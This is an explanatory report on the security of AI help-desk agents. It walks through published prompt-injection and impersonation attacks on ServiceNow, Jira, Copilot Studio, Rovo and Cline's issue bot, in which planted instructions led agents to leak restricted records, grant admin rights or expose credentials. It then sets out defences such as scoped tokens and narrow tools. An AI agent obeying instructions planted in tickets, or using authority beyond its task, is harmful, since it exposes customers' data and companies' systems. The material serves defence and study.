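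Costello judged the risk from these two errors alone to be fairly small. An outsider could send messages to a support employee under a trusted colleague's name, which would help with a scam, but could not see the replies. The agents made the errors far more serious, just as a new power had made the arrangement with Hardy's compiler dangerous. ServiceNow shipped an example agent that could create records in any table of a customer's database. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator got this agent to create a new user account and give it administrator rights.

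The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record, but the software accepted the answer from the same conversation, so the outsider, still posing as the administrator, could agree. Asking the requester to confirm can't catch an impostor, though it can catch a misunderstanding.

AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. That ranking is hard to test and benefits AppOmni commercially, but ServiceNow's own description supports the view that the flaw was serious. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, ServiceNow acknowledged that someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

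AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and told customers about the problem the same day, while customers running their own copies had to install an update. Public disclosure followed on 12 January 2026. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of exploitation, and an assessment of 14 January by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded none. (AppOmni's earlier finding about how ServiceNow's agents discover one another is a separate matter, though press reports often confuse the two.)

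ServiceNow first responded by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Costello argued that this fixed only one instance of a wider problem, because customers and other suppliers may have built their own connections the same way. Requiring a second factor at the linking step would have stopped the impersonation even if the secret had leaked.

The catalogue entry lists the flaw under "execution with unnecessary privileges", which emphasizes what the software could do once it was running. An agent with fewer privileges would certainly have done less damage, but the outsider would still have been impersonating the administrator and could have tried every other agent the administrator was allowed to use.

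### How a false identity passes the later checks

In both cases, the system treated a claim about identity as proof, and an agent acted on it. Instagram's recovery tool used Meta's own power over its users' accounts, which makes the tool a confused deputy, while the ServiceNow agent used the authority of the impersonated employee.

Limiting an agent to the rights of the user it is serving is normally sensible, because it stops a junior employee from using the help desk to read the chief executive's files. But the limit works only if the platform identifies the user correctly. Once the platform had accepted the outsider as an administrator, the same rule gave the agent an administrator's rights.

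Other safeguards can fail in the same way. Suppose a stranger persuades the kettle shop's desk to put a new email address on a customer's account, and then asks for store credit on an order delivered last week. The code that enforces the 30-day rule compares the right dates and correctly allows the credit. The ticket shows a refund to the account holder. An employee who reviews it later sees nothing wrong, because the only error is the assumption that the account holder made the request.

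A model that follows its instructions doesn't solve this either. In the retail test by Nakash and colleagues, GPT-4o almost always required the use of its authentication tool before a sensitive action. This protects customers only if the tool can distinguish them from strangers. If the tool approves everyone, as Instagram's recovery check in effect did for accounts without a second factor, the model can follow its instructions perfectly and still give a stranger the account.

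A plain web form with the same missing comparison would have sent the same reset links without any AI, and ServiceNow's shared secret was also a conventional mistake. But the agents connected that mistake to a wide range of actions that an outsider could request in ordinary language.

### What sound verification needs

Suppose the kettle shop's customer now asks the desk to change the email address on her account. She gives her name, postcode and an order number. These details help the desk find the right record, but many other people could know them. To prove her identity, she has to use something she registered before making the request, such as her old email address, her phone, an authenticator app that generates codes, or a passkey (a cryptographic credential stored on her device).

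These options differ in strength. AppOmni recommends authenticator apps over text messages, since criminals can persuade or bribe a phone company to move a victim's number to another SIM card. Krebs on Security recommends passkeys and physical security keys, but judged that even a text message, the weakest method Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the takeovers. A desk that currently accepts a name and a postcode would gain more from requiring any registered factor than from then switching to the strongest one.

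Ordinary software should check the customer's identity. The shop's software sends a one-time code to the email address already on the account, compares the customer's answer with it, and records a pass that covers that account for a few minutes. The tool that changes email addresses won't run without that pass. The model can ask the customer for the code and explain where to find it, but it can't accept anything else the customer says as proof of identity. A note in the ticket that the customer proved her identity last week doesn't replace the pass either.

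AppOmni warns that on ServiceNow, selecting a second factor in a connection's configuration does nothing unless the linking script also issues the challenge and validates the answer. Meta evidently meant its system to check addresses, too, but one path through the code didn't do it properly. Ordinary tests easily miss such a gap, because an honest user who types the registered address gets a link whether or not the system checks the address correctly. The useful tests are requests that should fail, such as one with an unregistered address or a valid code for a different account.

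Every channel needs an equally strong identity check. ServiceNow had one interface for outside agents that required a login, but the interface Costello used didn't, and both sent messages to the same queue. An outsider could therefore reach everything behind the login without logging in. The kettle shop could make the same mistake if its website required a code but its chat agent accepted a postcode. If the shop attaches the check to the operation that changes the address, rather than to each place where a customer can request the change, the check will apply to every new channel as well.

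Account recovery is the hardest case because the people who need it have often lost what would prove who they are, so strict checks will lock some of them out. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had helped 30% more people in the United States and Canada recover hacked accounts in the previous year, a benefit to weigh against the takeovers. Meta's planned fix will reject any email address that is not on the account, but the letter contains no plan for owners who can no longer open their old mailbox.

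A desk can prepare for that by asking customers to register a second factor or save backup codes while they still have access. For those who did neither, it can notify the old address and wait several days before making the change, so the real owner has time to object. The wait inconveniences honest customers, and it won't help if the owner never reads the old mailbox.

The remaining cases will probably go to an employee. People can trick human support staff too, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security. The Next Web was therefore too generous to human help desks when it argued that a human agent would have verified the requester before changing an Instagram account's address. If the employee will accept a postcode and a convincing story, an impostor who fails the chat agent's check can still succeed by asking for a person.

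## Instructions planted in tickets

An outsider who can't pass for a customer or an employee can still file a ticket with instructions for an AI agent written into it. The outsider doesn't need to talk to the agent, because the attack starts when someone with more access asks an agent to read the ticket.

Tickets suit this attack unusually well. A support desk has to accept text from strangers, and it can't easily screen out instructions because customers write in to ask for things. The employees who handle tickets can usually see far more than the people who file them. The desk also shows each ticket to whoever filed it, so an attacker may be able to read what an agent writes there. By contrast, someone who plants instructions on a web page has to get an agent to visit the page and then find a separate way to get data back.

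A stranger could plant an instruction in a complaint to the kettle shop. If a supervisor later asks the agent to summarise the open complaints, the agent reads the stranger's text while it has the supervisor's access to every customer's record. Even though the shop has identified the supervisor correctly, the agent may use that access to follow the stranger's instruction.

### From a restricted ticket to the attacker's own

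In November 2025, AppOmni published Aaron Costello's demonstration of this attack on ServiceNow. Costello also found the BodySnatcher flaw (CVE-2025-12420). Unlike in BodySnatcher, the attacker had a genuine account and did not impersonate anyone.

Costello created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He also deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and categorises tickets. The other can read, create or update any record in the tables that hold tickets and similar tasks.

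The low-privileged user filed a ticket with an instruction planted in its description. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, which is routine help-desk work. The agent read the description and treated the instruction as part of its task. It couldn't carry out the instruction alone, so ServiceNow's orchestrator, the component that matches tasks to agents, brought in the record-management agent.

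That agent ran with the administrator's rights. It read a restricted ticket and copied the description into the ticket that the low-privileged user had filed. The user only had to open their own ticket to read it.

ServiceNow's access rules worked as designed. They stopped the user from opening the restricted ticket and let an administrator open it. Restricting the chat channel to the administrator didn't help, because the attacker didn't need to use that channel. The system didn't check whether the administrator had asked for anything beyond a category.

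Costello had also left ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on. The protection may have missed the attack because a request to copy text between tickets looks much like ordinary support work, but AppOmni doesn't explain the failure. The firm also doesn't give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records. AppOmni describes these tests only briefly. The role change is the more serious result, because the attacker would keep the new access after the desk closed the ticket.

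### The default settings and ServiceNow's reply

Three default settings let the first agent recruit the second. The language model behind the agents had to support discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another, and both models that ServiceNow offered for this purpose did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents deployed to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be discoverable, which was the default once a customer published it. A customer could therefore connect a harmless reading agent to a powerful editing agent just by publishing both to the same chat assistant.

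These defaults alone were not enough for the attacks to succeed. AppOmni says such attacks work only if the agents' tools run without a person confirming each action, a step included in ServiceNow's supervised mode. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* names only the default setup as the condition for the attack.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly but, according to TechRadar, said it would not change the product. Costello agreed that the behaviour wasn't a bug in the AI, as The Hacker News reported, but objected to the default settings.

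It is partly reasonable for ServiceNow to call these features intended. Customers buy several agents so that one can pass work to another, and each agent kept to the rights of the person using it. A customer could also have prevented the attack by putting the two agents in separate teams. But AppOmni says that administrators often don't realise ServiceNow has grouped their agents, and people rarely change a setting they don't know about. Also, while each feature is intended on its own, no administrator who asks for a ticket's category intends the agents to publish the contents of another ticket.

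The defaults seem to have changed little since then. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026) says an administrator selects the chat assistants in which an agent becomes discoverable, so publishing an agent to an assistant still makes it discoverable there. The company's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026) list no change to agent discovery. By default, an agent runs as the logged-in user who invokes it, according to *Create an AI agent* (2025). The setting that would force every tool to run without supervision is still off by default, according to ServiceNow's reference page.

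On newly activated systems, ServiceNow now denies users access to agents by default unless an administrator grants it, whereas earlier releases allowed access. This closes some gaps but wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, in which the administrator, the only person with access to the agents, was the one using them.

Customers may have agents running that they did not choose to activate. Since December 2025, ServiceNow has automatically switched on certain AI features for new customers, according to its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* (2026). Many of these features only summarise or draft text, but some are agents.

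### Jira Service Management and Copilot Studio

The attack can work without agents recruiting one another. In June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of Cato Networks, a network security vendor, demonstrated a simpler version on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product (*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*).

Atlassian had just released a server that connects AI models to its products through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools and data. In the demonstration, an outsider submitted a support ticket containing a planted instruction. A support engineer then used Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's server, to process the ticket. The model followed the instruction, using the engineer's access to collect internal data the outsider should never have seen and write it into the ticket.

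Willison (2025) called this a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. A help desk agent tends to have all three. It needs customer records to answer questions, it reads untrusted content from customers, and it sends replies back to them.

Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule that blocks or flags tool calls that create, add or edit data. Cato sells a product that can enforce such a rule, but the advice fits the attack, because the theft would have failed if the software had refused to add internal data to a ticket the outsider could read, even though the model had already obeyed the instruction.

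Zenity, a security firm that specialises in AI agents, tested a service desk that ran with no employee involved. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey & Co had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for creating agents. Microsoft had showcased the original. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) dates Zenity's report to 7 July 2025, and Zenity presented the work at the Black Hat security conference that August.

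In this test, the planted instruction arrived by email. The agent read every message that reached its inbox, looked up customer details in Salesforce and forwarded requests to the right employee. An outsider's email caused it to retrieve customer records through its own Salesforce connection and send them back in a reply. In an earlier stage, Zenity got the agent to reveal which tools and files it had, so the attacker didn't need inside knowledge.

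The attacker therefore borrowed different authority in the two tests. The Jira agent could see what one engineer could see, and that engineer had to start it. The Copilot Studio agent had standing access to the customer database, and any email could start it. An outsider could attack it even at night, and the damage depended on what the company had connected to the agent, not on who was on duty.

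Zenity recommends specifying exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. This works for an internal help desk, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from people the company has never heard from. Such a desk would do better to verify the sender's identity and then let the agent look up only that customer's records.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid an $8,000 bounty and fixed it in April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it. Zenity Labs found that its original messages no longer worked and inferred that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program meant to detect planted instructions. Zenity expects other wordings to get through. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but researchers found a similar weakness a year later. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records Capsule Security's finding that outsiders could use public forms to extract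 company data through Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

A ticket can also reach agents outside the support desk. *Pwn the Enterprise* summarises another Zenity demonstration, in which an attacker's email to a support address automatically became a Jira ticket. When a developer later used the coding assistant Cursor on the ticket, Cursor collected secret keys from the developer's computer and sent them to the attacker. Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Ticket systems that turn strangers' emails into tickets don't meet that condition, and Zenity found hundreds of mailboxes that appeared to feed such systems.

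### Two routes into Atlassian's Rovo

Two security firms reported attacks on Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, within days of each other in August 2026. Both demonstrations reached the data a help desk keeps in Jira, though neither started with a ticket.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a file containing a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and internal documents, then opens a web address on the attacker's site with their contents added to the address. The attacker reads the data in the site's logs. PromptArmor says support tickets could carry the instruction equally well, which is plausible because Rovo reads both, but the published demonstration used only the file.

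Rovo sent data out by opening a web page, and it did so without asking for approval. That made opening the page a write action, although it looks like one that only reads. Disabling web search for the whole organisation didn't prevent this, because Rovo kept the tool for opening search results. A rule that stopped Rovo from opening addresses it had assembled itself would have blocked this route.

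PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May, and Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number. PromptArmor said Rovo was still vulnerable when it published its report on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a later fix.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the other attack, which began when an employee clicked a link that filled Rovo's chat box with the attacker's instructions. Rovo ran them as if the employee had typed them, and its web-research agent then sent company data out. Rovo did not require the employee to confirm that they wanted to run text supplied by a link. Atlassian has fixed this flaw.

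Varonis suggests that far more than Jira was at risk. When the researchers asked Rovo which sources it could read, it listed Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and databases, among others. A model's description of its own access is weaker evidence than an inspection of its permissions. Rovo's access also depends on what each customer connects.

The five main demonstrations compare as follows:

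| Demonstration | Entry point | Borrowed authority | Way out | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppOmni, ServiceNow | Ticket | Administrator's | Attacker's ticket | Asked for a category |
| Waizel and colleagues, Jira | Ticket | Support engineer's | Attacker's ticket | Processed the ticket with AI |
| Zenity Labs, Copilot Studio | Email | Agent's own | Email reply | Nothing |
| PromptArmor, Rovo | Uploaded file | Employee's | Attacker's website | Uploaded a file and asked for help |
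| Varonis, Rovo | Link | Employee's | Web-research agent | Clicked the link |

In every case the agent had more access than the task required, and it could send the result somewhere the attacker could see. The channels it could use have little in common, so blocking only one, such as web search, offers limited protection. Software that tracked untrusted text and restricted what the agent could do after reading it would address all five more directly.

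### What an attacker can do to a ticket

Copying secrets into a ticket is the kind of manipulation with the strongest evidence. AppOmni and Waizel and colleagues both demonstrated it, on different products and with different models. In each case the attacker read the secrets in the ticket, which the desk normally shows to its author, so the company's network would have shown no unusual traffic to an unknown website.

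The evidence that planted instructions can change a ticket's status or priority is indirect. Costello's record-management agent could update both fields on any ticket, but he didn't report changing either. If an agent can edit a ticket's description, getting it to change these fields is probably no harder. Closing another customer's fraud report would delay the investigation, and raising the priority of a false request might hurry an employee into approving it. Neither attack would require a way to send data out of the desk.

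Forged history is text or data that later readers mistake for a genuine record. The closest demonstration of this altered customer records rather than tickets. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, in which an outsider used a public web form to create malicious support cases. When a sales employee asked Einstein about open cases, it replaced the email addresses on the company's contact records with ones the attacker chose. The attack worked only if the company had enabled a particular optional action. In August 2025 Salesforce said its engineers were working on a fix but gave no date.

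If a planted instruction changed a customer's address at the kettle shop, the shop would send its one-time codes to the attacker. The identity check before an address change therefore has to cover changes an employee's agent makes as well as those a customer requests.

The evidence for attacks using forged comments is weaker. Waizel and colleagues describe, but did not demonstrate, an attack in which an instruction in one request makes an agent add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake maintenance page. An engineer follows the link and infects their computer. The individual steps look feasible, since the researchers' test had an agent write in a ticket, but nobody has shown that an agent would edit a whole queue without stopping or attracting attention.

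By default, a ServiceNow agent runs as the logged-in user, and according to the company's documentation, the system records the agent's actions in that user's name. If an administrator were logged in, a false note that a customer had passed an identity check would carry the administrator's name, which could make the forgery more convincing.

ServiceNow has added a validation feature for changes that AI makes to records, but it is off by default. It applies the rules that govern the platform's forms, so it could catch an agent that left a mandatory field blank, but it would not catch a false statement in a properly completed field.

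### The Cline compromise

The clearest case of real damage comes from the public issue tracker of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Users report problems by opening issues on GitHub, much as they would file tickets with a support desk. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent, running on Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open one.

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, people who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says that OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the release was unchanged, and the attacker accessed no user data.

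The issue-reading agent's permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. But it could also run commands on the machine that hosted it, and it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with that storage and so gain access to the publishing credentials. The Hacker News (2026) attributed the weakness to excessive permissions. Either removing the agent's ability to run commands or separating its storage from the publishing job's would have blocked this route.

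Khan (2026), the security researcher who discovered the weakness, found signs that someone had tampered with the storage between 31 January and 3 February. In *Clinejection*, he called the agent the most obvious entry point but said at first that it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) later reported stronger evidence from a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue with an instruction planted in its title, then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The same account opened and closed more test issues until 31 January, the day the signs of tampering begin.

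This timing makes the agent the likely entry point. But the attacker deleted the scripts that the instruction led to, and Bargury could not recover them, so outsiders cannot trace the whole theft. Rizwan also explains the incident through the agent's weakness, but he describes what an attacker could do with it and doesn't identify the issue the thief used.

The attacker disguised the ticket's history by retitling the issue from their own account, so the new title isn't evidence that the agent altered the record.

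Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Khan reported the weakness on 1 January and got no response to this or several later messages. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. It then tried to revoke the publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one, which left the stolen credential active. Revoking it would have prevented the release.

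The actual harm seems to have been small. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but one machine can download a program more than once, so the title probably overstates what is known. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter trying to prove a point. But an attacker could have used the same credential to distribute malicious software, and the number of downloads would then have mattered much more.

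The other cases have no known victims. AppOmni, Cato, Zenity, PromptArmor and Varonis all reported their own tests. PointGuard AI's *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration* (2026) says nobody had publicly confirmed a real attack using the Rovo flaws. The OECD entry on Capsule Security's finding describes direct harm and actual exploitation, but the only event it recounts is a discovery by researchers.

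A company could easily miss a theft of this kind. When PromptArmor's test user reopened the Rovo chat, it showed the suggested ticket updates and no trace of the attack. Cline's audit on 11 February correctly found that there had been no unauthorised releases so far, and the company assured Khan that the old credentials no longer worked. Six days later the thief used one of them, and the company learned that it still worked.

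## Limiting what the agent can reach

The thief could publish a release of Cline because the stolen credential worked for whoever held it. Most credentials that agents use work this way. An agent's software usually sends an access token, a string of characters, with each request. The receiving service checks that the token is valid and permits the operation, but it normally can't detect whether the agent has been misled or someone else is using the token.

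Many of these tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program part of their access without sharing a password. Each token lists scopes, each of which specifies a kind of data and what the program may do with it. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft 365. A program with the scope User.Read can read the profile of the person who signed in. With User.Read.All, it can read the profiles of everyone in the organisation.

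That suffix mattered in a test by Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a security consultancy. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes a large company's AI assistant whose server was running in a debugging mode that publicly exposed an administrator's password. The administration pages displayed employees' live tokens, one of which included the User.Read.All permission for a directory of millions of employee accounts. The researchers confirmed the access with a sample request and reported the problem, which the company has since fixed.

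Nobody had to mislead the model, so making it harder to manipulate would have made no difference. Turning off the debugging mode would have prevented this leak, and giving the tokens a smaller scope would have limited the damage from any leak. The assistant apparently kept the tokens so that employees could sign in, which requires only the User.Read permission.

Excess permission of this kind seems common. Longo and colleagues found many Microsoft 365 apps that requested access across a whole organisation, although they could obtain both a description and a permission list for only 1,069 of more than 8,000 apps. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills (add-on packages for AI agents) and confirmed that 6,590, just under 10%, took actions beyond what the user's task required.

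Developers are only partly to blame, because the available scopes are often coarse. *OAuthHub* (2026) looked at 62 apps that use Google's scopes and found that most had to request general read and write permission when they needed only a small subset of the data. (The study inferred those needs from the apps' descriptions, so the result is approximate.)

### How agents get their tokens

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026 revision) describes how agents that use the protocol can get tokens through OAuth. When the agent's software contacts a tool server without a token, the server refuses and should list the scopes it requires. The user approves them at a separate authorisation server, which issues the token. The tool server must reject any token issued for a different server. If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses again and the software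 can request more scopes.

A desk can therefore start its agent with very little access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a token that covers only low-risk reading and discovery, and adding further scopes when the agent first needs them. It also warns developers not to treat the scopes in a token as a substitute for the server's own checks.

However, the token tends to accumulate permissions. When the software requests a new scope, it also requests all the earlier ones again, so an agent that needed refund rights once may keep them for the rest of the day. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that the July revision made this explicit so that long tasks wouldn't lose permissions halfway through. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that a permission granted three hours earlier still works, and that a server has no standard way to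 check how recently the user logged in. WorkOS sells login software that fills this gap, but its description of the standard is accurate.

The agent must also not approve the extra access itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text planted on web pages got browser agents to authorise access not mentioned in their tasks. If a service desk's agent can operate a consent page, it can expand its own permissions.

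All of this is optional under the standard, and many servers omit it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. About 41% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. The 41% overstates the danger, because most of the open servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database, where any visitor could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

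### Whose authority the agent uses

A company can give its agent a service account, which is the agent's own login and has the same rights no matter who is asking, or it can have the agent act on behalf of a named user. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls the first kind of access "application permissions" and the second "delegated permissions." Under delegated permissions, the agent can reach only what the signed-in user can reach.

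A service account is easier to set up, but the database receives the same login every time, so it can't block employees from records they aren't entitled to see. The agent can then become a confused deputy. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks for everyone's salary and gets the list because the agent can read the personnel database.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports a month-long authorised attack test on two agents that a company's employees were using in Slack. One was an IT and security assistant, and the other helped developers. The agents acted through over-privileged service accounts instead of using the requester's permissions. In threads with several participants, they also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Checking the requester's permissions before each call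 would have stopped the first failure. Preventing the second would also have required the software to track which participant was asking.

A server can accidentally let several callers share one account. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 Model Context Protocol servers and found that 46.4% either had no authorisation check or reused an earlier approval without checking who was now calling. In the second case, one person logs in, the server stores the approval, and the next caller gets that person's access.

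The usual remedy is a token that identifies both the agent and the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user and nobody can later tell which one acted. GitLab's *Composite identity* (2025) describes a working version on its software-development platform, where one token combines the agent's service account with the human who made the request. GitLab denies the request if either lacks access to the project. Scheduled jobs are an exception, since no human starts them.

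An internal IT help desk can often use such tokens because employees already have accounts on the systems involved. The kettle shop can't use them for refunds because its customers have no login at the payment processor. Refunds therefore have to run on the shop's credentials, and the shop's software must work out what each customer is entitled to.

### The intersection rule

An action should run only if it falls within three sets at once:

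allowed actions = A ∩ R ∩ T

A is what the agent's credentials allow, R is what the requester is entitled to, and T is what the task needs. The symbol ∩ means the overlap, so adding a set can only shrink the result. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has proved her identity and asked for a refund:

| Proposed action | In A? | In R? | In T? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund her kettle to her original card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
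| Refund another customer's toaster | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Change the email address on her account | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Close her account | No | Yes | No | Blocked |

Commercial products already apply the first two sets. Microsoft describes a program's effective permission as the overlap between what the user may do and what the program may do. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* describes a setting that lets an administrator list the roles an agent may use. The agent gets only the listed roles that the user also holds. The setting has no effect on an agent that runs as an "AI user", ServiceNow's term for a fixed identity with its own roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* advises against running an agent as an AI user unless the agent has a specific need for it.

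The third set matters most in the table's third row. The customer may change her address and the agent has a tool for it, but dealing with a cracked kettle doesn't require an address change. *OverAct* (2026) tested this kind of limit on agents with access to private data. Giving an agent an exact list of the tools its task required substantially reduced what it accessed, and it completed as many tasks as before.

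However, someone had to know the right list beforehand. A service desk can do this more easily than most users of agents, because it handles the same few kinds of request and can write a list for each. But if the model picks the list after reading the ticket, a planted instruction can influence the choice. Using the customer's selection on a web form to pick the list is safer, provided the software limits the choices to what a customer may ask for.

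Even a careful administrator may find that a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google resource tasks, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient, none could be reduced, and each allowed something the others didn't. To read the description of a project in Google's BigQuery database service, a program can hold either a scope that covers 286 operations, including writes, or a read-only scope that covers 565. The safer choice depends on whether the company is more worried about damage or disclosure.

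Some choices are much easier, such as the one between two Microsoft permissions that let a program list and create access grants. One reaches 355 endpoints, the addresses where programs request operations, and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft's four-point scale gives both the highest rating. An administrator who relied on the rating would see no reason to prefer the smaller one. Xu's tasks come from tables, not from agents at work, so the percentages don't measure how often a service desk would face this problem.

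### When the requester is an administrator

Suppose a supervisor asks the shop's agent to deal with the open complaints. One complaint contains a planted instruction to refund an order that doesn't qualify. The agent's credentials allow refunds, the supervisor may refund any order, and dealing with complaints sometimes requires a refund. None of these three limits blocks the planted refund, so it goes through.

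The rule considers only the supervisor who asked for the work, not the stranger whose text led to the refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker as effectively initiating such an action with the user's authority. R restricts the agent less when the user has more access, which is why AppOmni's demonstration on ServiceNow needed an administrator to open the conversation. A narrow task still helps, because refunds would fall outside T if the supervisor had asked only for a summary.

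*Conflux* (2026) closes the gap by allowing an action only if everyone whose input influenced it is authorised for it. The stranger isn't entitled to that refund, so the agent can no longer issue it on the supervisor's authority alone.

Under the stricter rule, reading a harmless message can block legitimate work. *Conflux* describes an agent that could complete one person's task if it acted immediately, but not after reading a second person's input. At the shop, a supervisor may want to give a customer a refund after the deadline as a goodwill gesture. The rule would block this refund because the customer isn't entitled to it and her complaint prompted it. The supervisor would have to authorise it separately, after seeing the details.

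The rule also depends on knowing who wrote what. During long conversations, an agent's software often condenses earlier messages into a summary to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows that the summary can mix text from the user, the tools and an attacker, all under the user's label. Suppose a system has only this text to go on. If it accepts genuine records with probability p_L and forged ones with probability p_A, then

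p_L − p_A ≤ TV

where TV is again the total variation distance, this time between the genuine and the forged text. If an attacker can write something indistinguishable from a genuine record, TV is 0 and the system accepts forgeries as often as the real thing. A better summary or a stronger model can't change this. The remedy in the paper is to derive permissions only from messages that the software saw the user send, while the agent goes on reading the summary.

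### Narrower tools

The shop can avoid some of these difficulties by building tools that don't let the agent do the wrong thing. A general refund tool might accept an order number, an amount and a destination, while a narrow one accepts only the order number. The narrow tool's code looks up the remaining refundable amount in the payment record and sends it to the original payment method.

The refund tool has no fields for the amount or destination, so the agent can't refund more than the customer paid, send the money to a stranger's card, or turn it into a gift card. This holds even if a planted instruction or a sad story completely convinces the model. A second refund on the same order also fails because nothing is left to refund.

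The tool still has to check that the order belongs to the customer, and it should take her identity from the verified login, not from anything the model supplies. Otherwise, anyone with a packing slip could trigger a refund. Under Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a server must likewise not accept possession of a server-issued identifier, such as a shopping-cart number, as proof of identity. The narrow tool also cannot detect a false claim that the kettle arrived broken. A customer who has closed her old card will need an employee's help because the tool cannot pay her.

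The same approach suits the other tools. The email tool can reply only to the address on the account. The ticket tool can add only internal notes, which customers cannot see, and it cannot rewrite earlier messages. These ticket limits would have stopped the attackers in the cases AppOmni and Cato described from reading stolen data in their own tickets.

If the shop leaves the general tool in place and tells the model to prefer the narrow one, the model may still use the general tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could complete the task. Six models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

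Temporary errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. Newer models have since replaced the models tested and may do better. But the test included no attacks, and withholding broad tools prevents an agent from falling back on them when a narrow one times out.

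### Read-only defaults, short-lived tokens and caps

A new agent should start with read-only tools and gain each write action when the desk has a use for it. The trend is toward more write access. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools in which those that change something rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Read-only access can still expose private data. The read-only scope User.Read.All, for example, lets an application read the full profile of every user in the organization. An order lookup should return only the verified customer's orders.

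Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. They would probably have helped Cline, where about two weeks passed between the signs of tampering and the unauthorised release. They do little against a hijacked agent, which makes its forbidden calls while its token is still valid. Access may also continue after a token expires. According to Microsoft's documentation, a program may hold a long-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token. In Beede's test, access to GitHub continued even after a user had explicitly disconnected it. A desk should therefore check that revocation has worked by trying the old credential.

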